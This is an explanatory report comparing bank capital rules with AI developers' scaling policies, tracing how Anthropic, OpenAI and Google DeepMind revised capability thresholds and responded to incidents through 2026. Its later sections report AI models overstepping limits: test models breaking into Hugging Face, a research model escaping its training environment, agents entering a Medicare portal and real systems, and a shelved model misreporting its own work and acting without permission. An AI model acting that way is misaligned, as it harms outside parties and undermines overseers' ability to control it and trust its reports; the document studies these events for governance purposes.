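In December 2017 the Basel Committee limited how much a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Once the rule is fully in force, a bank's total requirement must be at least 72.5% of what the standard formulas would produce. If the standard formulas require €100 million and the bank's models produce €50 million, the bank needs €72.5 million, and lowering its estimates further would not reduce that amount. The committee also set minimum values for some of the estimates and gave banks less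 freedom in calculating the rest.

For loans to unrated companies, the floor is 72.5% of €8, or €5.80 per €100 lent. That is far above the €1.90 that banks in the German data held against the safest group of loans, and close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied. But the floor applies to the bank's total and not to each loan. A bank with equal amounts in all four groups would hold €6.50 per €100 on its own estimates, which is already above the floor, so the floor would not raise its capital even though actual defaults implied €9.40.

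Governments have been slow to adopt the floor. The European Union began at 50% in 2025, moved to 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with temporary concessions for some loans. The bank in the example would therefore have needed only €55 million in 2026. The United Kingdom is due to start in January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030.

Since the financial crisis, American law has instead required the largest banks to meet the higher of the standard capital requirement and the one based on their own models, so a low estimate cannot take them below the standard requirement. A 2023 proposal would have stopped them from using their own models for credit risk, but regulators did not adopt it. On March 19, 2026, regulators issued a new package of proposals for banks of all sizes, according to Columbia Law School's blog on corporate law and finance.

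Regulators have not abandoned internal models. They have kept the bank's knowledge as one input and stopped relying on it alone.

### How far the lesson carries to AI

Trading models are the easiest kind of self-assessment to check, because each one faces about 250 tests a year. Default estimates are harder to check. For the safest German loans, banks predicted about 6 defaults a year per 10,000, but the actual number was 53. A supervisor checking 100 of these loans would still have had a 59% chance of seeing no defaults in a given year. Detecting the problem took hundreds of thousands of observations from many banks.

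An estimate of the chance that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe is even harder to check than a bank's estimate of its losses, because a developer can be badly wrong and still see no catastrophe while the model is in use. Bank supervisors had daily loss figures, the power to approve models in advance and a public confidence level, and banks still gave them estimates that were too low. An AI developer that also writes its own test has more room to err in its own favour.

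The comparison has limits. A bank saves money with every reduction in its risk estimate, so it always has some reason to understate the figure. An AI developer has little reason to understate what its model can do unless the model is close to a capability threshold and crossing it would delay a release or require expensive safeguards. This makes the JPMorgan case more relevant to AI than the German loans, since the unit changed its risk model when it was over the limit. Developers that are short of money may also be more tempted than rich ones, as banks with little capital were.

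Plosser and Santos could detect bias in banks' risk estimates without waiting for defaults, because several banks had assessed the same borrower. Several independent teams could likewise estimate the risk of the same AI model before any disaster, and a regulator could check whether the developer's estimate was consistently the lowest. Agreement would not prove the estimates right, because all the teams might share the same mistaken assumptions.

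The floor also has a rough equivalent, a minimum set of safeguards for every model above a certain size or capability, however low the developer's own estimate of the risk. Developers of safe models would pay for protection they did not need, as banks with safe loans do under the floor. Choosing the minimum would be harder than in banking, where the Basel Committee could take a percentage of an existing formula.

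## How AI developers' written thresholds changed, 2023 to 2026

*Threshold drift* is any loosening or tightening over time of a developer's capability thresholds, how it tests for them, or what it requires of itself once a model crosses one. A developer can relax a threshold without rewriting it by testing less often, much as JPMorgan's trading unit got back under its risk limit by changing how it measured risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their scaling policies often enough for outsiders to compare the versions clause by clause.

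### Anthropic's early revisions

Anthropic published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between September 2023 and July 2026. The early versions grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 applied to more dangerous ones, such as models that could help people make biological weapons. The table sorts the main changes, most of which appear in the changelog of version 3.4 (2026).

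| Version | Looser | Tighter | Redefined or measured differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | The threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided becomes a "checkpoint" that triggers more tests | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; new internal reports | Testing interval goes from three months to six; a general case for safety replaces preset tests |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | AI research threshold splits in two |
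| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | – | – |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Implied pause, lower AI research threshold, and nuclear, radiological and cyber references all go | New sabotage threshold; Risk Reports; safety roadmap | A "strong argument" for safety replaces fixed lists of future safeguards |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | – | – | Clearer AI research threshold |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | – | Anthropic's trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | – |
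| 3.3 (May 2026) | – | – | New wording for novel weapons |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Fewer employees must receive the full Risk Report | Anthropic must disclose each redaction | New test for AI research |

Version 2.0 followed a review in which Anthropic found that it had missed some of its own requirements (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished its latest tests three days past the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the tests were not designed to show that a model would stay below the threshold after a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then doubled the testing interval to six months and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates.

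Anthropic said it lengthened the interval to six months because the earlier deadline had made teams rush their tests instead of improving them. That is plausible, but six months can be a long time. Before the release of Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic's models improved as much in 134 days as they would have in a year at the earlier rate. Version 2.0 also required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which limited how far a model could improve between tests.

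Version 2.2 changed only a footnote. ASL-3 includes protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Previously, the only thieves this protection did not have to stop were highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic now extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. It argued that a biological disaster becomes likely when many people have unguarded access to a model, and that they were more likely to get that access through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through theft. But an insider could post the stolen weights online, which would give the same people a copy without outside safeguards.

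### The end of the implied pause

The opening of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 removed that language.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include keeping its ASL-3 protections. Its recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to resist hackers working for most states, but Anthropic does not promise to provide that security on its own.

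Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case Anthropic must do at least as well. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, where competition puts the most pressure on safety. If both companies were a month away from a highly capable model, for example, Anthropic would have no lead and the competitor would have no strong case for safety.

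The old commitment also had exceptions, which grew over time, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Both versions started with strong safeguards that Anthropic needed a reason to weaken, whereas version 3.0 starts with weaker ones that Anthropic adds to if it has a clear lead or its rivals do the same.

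If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other developers would create much of the risk anyway, it must explain this in a Risk Report. Both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the report. This requires more disclosure than the old exception did, though disclosure does not make a model any safer.

Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were close to reaching. The earlier policy had two levels for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and Anthropic then had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 kept only the higher level, which applied to a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic did not explain why it dropped nuclear, radiological and cyber risks.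 Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to believe they were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### Two thresholds that Anthropic reworded in 2026

In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold for novel weapons if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The weapon had to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the model must be able to replace one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy the weapon without recruiting one. The damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

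One part of the new wording is therefore stricter and the other laxer. A model that halved a team's work but left it needing a specialist could cross the old threshold but not the new one. Only the new threshold would be crossed by a model that replaced the specialist for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19. Anthropic also suggests comparing the team with one that has only the best models of 2023, which stops the comparison from becoming more lenient every year as weaker models spread.

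The AI research threshold changed more often. Readers could take "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" to mean that researchers had become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the overall progress in AI capabilities, which is harder to achieve. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, twice the progress means 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

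In July, Anthropic ruled out another way of reaching the threshold, in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose models normally improve by 16 points a year on some index, and progress would have slowed to 8 points, but AI tools keep it at 16. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but the threshold is not met because the rate has not risen above its old level. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect AI research that keeps accelerating, and the research in this example might not. The July text also added or kept easier routes to the threshold. A model counts if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, and Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

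### OpenAI's 2023 framework and version 2

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released in April, removed the low and medium levels. Neither had prevented a release, so the practical effect was small, but outsiders could no longer see a model move from low to medium before it reached High. OpenAI also removed persuasion, which it said it would handle through its rules on how people and models may behave. It now tracks only risks that meet five tests. For example, the harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries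 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Slow damage to public debate would have trouble passing those tests.

OpenAI loosened the wording of its weapons threshold in one important way. In 2023, a model was Critical if it gave anyone, even someone with no training, meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. Such a model would now be High, so OpenAI could continue developing it and could release it with enough safeguards. A model is now Critical only if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human help.

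OpenAI also tightened part of the High level by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021. If each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of making a pathogen by two percentage points, the fifth model's increase is only two points over the fourth model but ten points over the 2021 tools.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological threats, and a model's ability to replicate itself, into "research categories", which it studies without setting a firm threshold. It added research categories for models that deliberately underperform on tests or undermine their own safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring tests of models that it had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose).

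A larger revision may follow. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as release. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from research to public release. OpenAI now requires safety cases, as British offshore regulators do, and a review before a model moves to the next stage. These requirements tighten the process but do not by themselves show where any new threshold will be.

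### Google DeepMind and the other companies

Google DeepMind published three versions of its Frontier Safety Framework between May 2024 and September 2025. In the first, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. In the second, published in February 2025, it promised only regular tests. It also dropped a general threshold for autonomy, but recommended a security level for each remaining threshold and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers.

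In the third version, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. Google DeepMind also committed to reviewing the case for a model's safety before some large internal uses; the earlier review had focused on release. But it made its cyber threshold less precise. In the second version, the threshold was whether a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. The third version uses expected harm "at severe scale", which accounts for how likely an attack is but is harder for an outsider to check than the tenfold figure.

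The other nine companies with policies have shorter histories, and most of them published their first policy only in 2024 or 2025.

### What the competitor clauses allow

In early 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each added a *competitor clause*, a provision that lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. In its brief version, Google DeepMind warns that its use of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

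OpenAI's clause has more conditions. The company must confirm that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It must then announce that it is adjusting its own safeguards, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

These conditions would prevent OpenAI from copying the rival, but they may not prevent a large reduction in its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's equally capable model blocks none. OpenAI could argue that dropping to 60% would add little risk, since anyone it refused could already use the other model, and it would still be more protective than the rival. But if the rival later withdrew or fixed its model, OpenAI's weaker safeguards would matter a great deal, and the clause does not clearly require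 OpenAI to restore the stronger ones.

Anthropic's version 3.0 goes further than a clause of this kind because it changes the starting point. Anthropic also made the change in advance, writing in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen".

### Two explanations for the changes

A critic could argue that developers promised to stop while the danger was distant, then weakened the promise because of competition and cost as their models got closer to it. Anthropic accepts part of this account. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) blames an "anti-regulatory political climate" and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. It notes that a report from RAND, a research institute, found the highest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future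 safeguards so that they were easy to satisfy, but it says this would have betrayed the intention behind them.

The other explanation is that the early thresholds were badly specified and companies have become more candid about it. Anthropic had expected that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that this would persuade governments to act. Instead, its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the test results did not prove that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the result was still ambiguous. By the time such trials ended, more powerful models were available.

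Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, also argues that if crossing a threshold would force a company to pause, the company has a reason to decide that its model has not crossed it. If the consequences were milder, the company might describe the danger to the public more honestly. The same problem arises in Coglianese and Lazer's model, where a firm avoids finding hazards that it would have to pay to fix.

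Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but came to see it more positively. They think that if Anthropic could not make a model safe enough, its three options were to pause, invoke its old exception, or drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third to leaving in place a promise that the company would not honour. They still think version 3.0 makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return.

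Other critics say Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding. Karnofsky calls the move away from "implied" pause commitments the biggest change in version 3.0, but these critics think the promise was more than implied. They have a good point about how the policy worked in practice, because Anthropic got credit for more than two years for a promise whose exception was in a footnote.

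### Whether changes came as models approached the thresholds

If competition and cost drove the changes, companies would have loosened a threshold shortly before or after a model came close to it. Several dates fit this pattern.

| Change | What was happening to the models | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: OpenAI removes help for untrained people from its top weapons level | Two months earlier, it had judged its models close to helping novices make known biological threats | Looser |
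| May 14, 2025: Anthropic excludes more insiders | Eight days later, it first released a model under ASL-3 | Looser |
| September 2025: Google DeepMind drops its tenfold test for cyberattacks | Earlier in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the warning level for that threshold | Redefined |
| February 24, 2026: Anthropic drops its lower AI research threshold | Two weeks earlier, it had said that ruling out this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" | Looser |
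| July 8, 2026: Anthropic rewrites its AI research threshold | Four months later, it said it had met the new one | Redefined |
| August 18, 2026: OpenAI announces new safeguards and a revised framework | Eleven days earlier, it had decided that its Astra model might be Critical for cyber risk | Tighter |

Some of these matches could be coincidences, because the companies revise their policies often. Between February 24 and July 8, 2026, every day was within three weeks of an Anthropic revision. The February 24 change is harder to dismiss as a coincidence, since it was Anthropic's first in nine months. But it was a complete rewrite, which must have taken some time, so Anthropic probably did not begin it because of a problem it had noticed two weeks before. However, Anthropic had already raised the same problem when it released an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5.

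Companies have also left a threshold's wording unchanged as a model approached it. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its next models would probably be High for cyber risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it quoted the same definition as in April 2025. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that definition. The changes it had made by then were mostly costly and strict. They included monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and a two-week pause in some training.

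Anthropic also kept the main wording of its threshold for known biological weapons, although its models approached that threshold before any other. Ambiguous tests cannot easily explain why Anthropic kept this threshold but dropped the pause commitment, because biology is Anthropic's own example of ambiguity. Cost is a better explanation, since Anthropic says it could provide ASL-3 safeguards at a reasonable cost but did not think it could meet the highest requirements alone. This explanation fits the lower AI research threshold less well, because that threshold mainly required a written case for safety, and Anthropic had just published a similar document for Claude Opus 4.6.

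Most of the provisions Anthropic tightened deal with what it must publish and who reviews it, or set thresholds for abilities that its models did not yet clearly have. The provisions it loosened more often deal with what it must do before it trains or releases a model. This pattern is more likely from a company that had become more open about its risks but less willing to stop for them than from one that was only correcting early mistakes.

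Karnofsky's claim about incentives has had one test so far. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Anthropic therefore declared the threshold met before it had to, as Karnofsky's argument would predict.

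But Anthropic made the announcement in an amended prospectus, shortly before it first sold shares to the public. A company that leaves an important risk out of a prospectus can owe its investors damages. That liability may therefore have prompted the announcement as much as a less demanding scaling policy did.

### Why companies now keep a separate document for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second document, written to satisfy laws such as California's SB 53. Anthropic's is the *Frontier Compliance Framework*. According to version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and the company deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the one it needs under the European Code of Practice.

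Developers have good practical reasons to keep separate documents for legal compliance. SB 53 applies to much smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. The European Code also covers harmful manipulation, so OpenAI includes it in its compliance document, although it removed persuasion from its own framework. OpenAI has not yet set tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". Anthropic's compliance document covers the nuclear, radiological and cyber risks that version 3.0 of its own framework left out.

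The separation also affects which promises a state can enforce. OpenAI's legal document uses the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical cyber capability, almost word for word, as its third tier. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the part of the legal document on mitigation, OpenAI promises only that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If OpenAI kept developing a model when the framework required it to stop, California would have a harder case than if the legal document contained the same requirement.

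A developer can change its legal framework or its voluntary policy on its own. SB 53 requires it to review the legal framework at least once a year and gives it 30 days to publish a material change, so it could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day, and explain the change four weeks later. Anthropic is stricter with its voluntary policy, promising to publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect.

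The rules against misleading statements still apply to a developer that claims to follow a voluntary policy while ignoring it.

### How the penalty rewards vague promises

When a law penalizes developers for violating their own frameworks, precise promises are more expensive than vague ones. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance each year of finishing some tests late. If it promises to test every three months, anyone with the dates can prove a violation, so its expected penalty is $200,000 a year under California's maximum penalty of $1 million. If it promises to test "regularly", the state might be able to prove a violation in only one late year out of 20, which would reduce the expected penalty to $10,000 a year.

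Raising the penalty gives the developer more reason to test on time, but even more reason to delete the deadline. At $100 million per violation, the precise promise would cost $20 million a year and the vague one $1 million.

The penalty also falls most heavily on breaches that are easy to prove, which may not be the most dangerous ones. If a law like SB 53 had applied to Anthropic's policy in 2024, the company's three-day delay would have been a clear violation. Anthropic also failed to get the best performance out of a model during some tests, which could have hidden a dangerous capability, but the state would have had more trouble proving that this broke the policy.

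Anthropic removed the three-month deadline before any such law existed, so legal penalties cannot explain that change. Having to admit publicly that it had missed a deadline may have been reason enough. OpenAI's legal document also shows that penalties do not make every part of a document vague. It defines most of its tiers for weapons and cyberattacks about as precisely as the Preparedness Framework does. It is less definite about what OpenAI will do in response, using phrases such as "appropriate safety margins".

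By contrast, Anthropic's safety roadmap sets goals that the company calls public targets, not "hard commitments", and some of them are unusually precise. One was to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal system that found jailbreaks in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic said it had only moderate confidence of success. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on October 6, 2026. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have advised against naming a date if missing it had carried a $1 million penalty.

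New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" might help, but a developer can describe a procedure in great detail without saying when it will stop. Braithwaite's proposal is more direct because the agency could refuse to approve a vague promise. A legislature could also write the most important promises, such as the testing interval, into the statute so that no developer could avoid a penalty by leaving them out.

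## What AI developers did when models reached their thresholds

By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released models that they thought might have crossed one of their own thresholds. The companies gave up little in the earliest cases. In the later ones, OpenAI held back training and cancelled a release, though its thresholds were only part of the reason.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

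In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed them and called the decision a precaution that its policy allowed. But the policy also required the stricter safeguards whenever Anthropic had not established that a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold, so on a plain reading, Anthropic's uncertainty made them compulsory. According to the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, TIME had reported that evaluators thought the model might help novices build biological weapons.

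Anthropic added filters that block a narrow class of information about weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights. If the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes and only 1 gigabyte could leave each hour, copying them would take about six weeks, which would give Anthropic time to notice.

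The filters needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions. Anthropic did not report a delay. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the safeguards when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which was less capable than Claude Opus 4, under the old safety level.

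OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology, a classification that requires adequate safeguards before release under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological harm. OpenAI had described its preparations in June, and it released the model with the safeguards in place.

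In both cases the company erred on the side of safety, which was easy to do because the safeguards were ready. Neither case shows what a company would do if crossing a threshold meant stopping work for months.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

A harder case came in August 2026, when OpenAI was developing a model called Astra. A few weeks earlier, during a test, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The two events overlapped, so it matters which one prompted each of OpenAI's decisions.

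| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused some frontier training for two weeks | Mainly the breach |
| August 7 | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out Critical cyber capability |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had held back | The new requirements were in place |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards adequate for release | Further tests |
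| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| September 28 | Confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on tests of honesty and staying within instructions |
| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | – |

The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this requirement as a commitment to pause, and reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

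OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, however. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing only the activities that did not yet meet its new security rules. On August 18, a "significant number" of them were still on hold, while others continued. OpenAI could defend this under the framework's wording, because in August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and it had its safeguards by the time it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Even if it had designated Astra Critical on August 7, it could have argued that specifying the safeguards that day ended the duty to halt.

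The threshold probably does not explain the two-week pause in training either. OpenAI at first gave both the breach and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but later wrote that it paused after the breach to give itself time to secure its training systems. The threshold more plausibly explains the steps that followed August 7, such as monitoring every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI said that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no figures for either.

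The evidence for the Critical designation was fairly strong. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra far outperformed the company's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on it. Experts also found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software.

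OpenAI announced the designation and cleared the model for release in the same document. It had trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, and Astra refused 91.5% of them in one set of attempts, compared with 59% for Sol. At that rate, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once if each attempt were independent, though real attempts are not. OpenAI also had other safeguards, including filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, and planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first. Reaching the threshold therefore changed how OpenAI released the model, but OpenAI alone decided that the changes were enough.

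Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the slowdown a positive sign, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but said its future would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is aligned, meaning it behaves as its developers intend.

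OpenAI had also reorganised the people who make these judgments. The Financial Times reported that it had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) and said that its leaders for cyber, biological and other risks all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

### The second pause and the shelved model

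On September 20, an OpenAI research model got around restrictions in its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI said it would not restart that training run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that agents had also probed government websites in unexpected ways.

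The monitoring had improved a great deal since July. OpenAI paused because its containment had failed, not because of a capability threshold; it already knew that its models had strong cyber abilities. It resumed on October 1 after moving frontier training offline. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and that they found new routes to the internet. Finding these routes in a deliberate test is much better than finding them by accident, but they suggest that the barriers will need constant attention.

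During the pause, OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing long tasks alone, but was less honest with users than the previous version about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

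This is the best evidence that a developer will give up a release for safety. But GPT-6.1 failed because of how it tended to behave, and the standard Jain described was not one of the framework's published thresholds, which concern what a model can do. Outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the framework, and could not have objected if OpenAI had quietly set a lower standard.

The loss is also hard to judge. OpenAI lost a product that was nearly ready, but it was already working on more capable ones, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If OpenAI would have released GPT-6.2 in November anyway, customers went without an improved model for about a month. OpenAI has said that its stricter requirements are slowing releases in general.

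### The breach of Hugging Face

Two OpenAI models caused the Hugging Face breach while OpenAI was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had weakened their usual refusals for the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had missed or discounted some evidence that other work was risky too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes test agents that had gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

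So the measurement was wrong, at least for deciding what to monitor. Critics go further and argue that the unreleased model had already crossed the Critical threshold. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that "a plain reading" of the framework supported this, because the model had worked independently over a weekend and found its own ways to attack (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this and later called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical.

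If the critics are right, OpenAI should have halted development of the model until it had specified safeguards. If OpenAI is right, a model below its highest threshold can break into another company, which suggests the threshold is too high to prevent this kind of harm.

The policy also put its strongest protections on released products. OpenAI concluded from later tests that those safeguards would have prevented the breach, but it had not used them in the research environment, where it had deliberately made the models more willing to attack. In a later simulation of that environment, Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's legal framework for California and the European Union has a similar gap, because OpenAI applies it to models released outside the company but only in some cases to internal use.

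### Smaller harms outside the policies

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

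OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, so no plausible change to the company's measurements would have made it apply to harm of this size. Extending the framework to every unauthorised login would turn it into a general security policy. But a developer can learn from such an incident, as a refinery can learn from a small gas release, because an agent that exceeds its instructions on a health portal might later do so with access to something more dangerous.

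Anthropic had similar failures. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real systems. It disclosed a fourth by September 9. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly by discounting signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. According to Qianlong, two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

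Three cases in 141,000 runs is about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a developer would expect about 21 incidents in a million such runs. The rate among runs that had a real internet connection must have been higher, since the others could not have reached anyone.

Anthropic had removed cyberattacks from its scaling policy in February 2026, so the policy did not cover the main risk in these cases. Its newer threshold for sabotage concerns much more serious harm. The earlier wording on cyberattacks might not have helped either, because the immediate causes were a faulty test environment and a model that ignored the available evidence. A rule requiring secure test environments would have been more useful than a different capability threshold.

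Anthropic seems to have changed its view of its own situation as these cases emerged. In August it argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By late September it had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, Qianlong reports.

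### Deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold

The Hugging Face case shows that underestimating a model can have serious consequences, yet developers must judge what their models can do with every release. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold for known weapons.

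The threshold for novel weapons requires that a model could replace a leading weapons specialist, which nobody can test directly. Anthropic has to give the model safer tasks that need some of the same skills, and then judge how much it can infer from the results.

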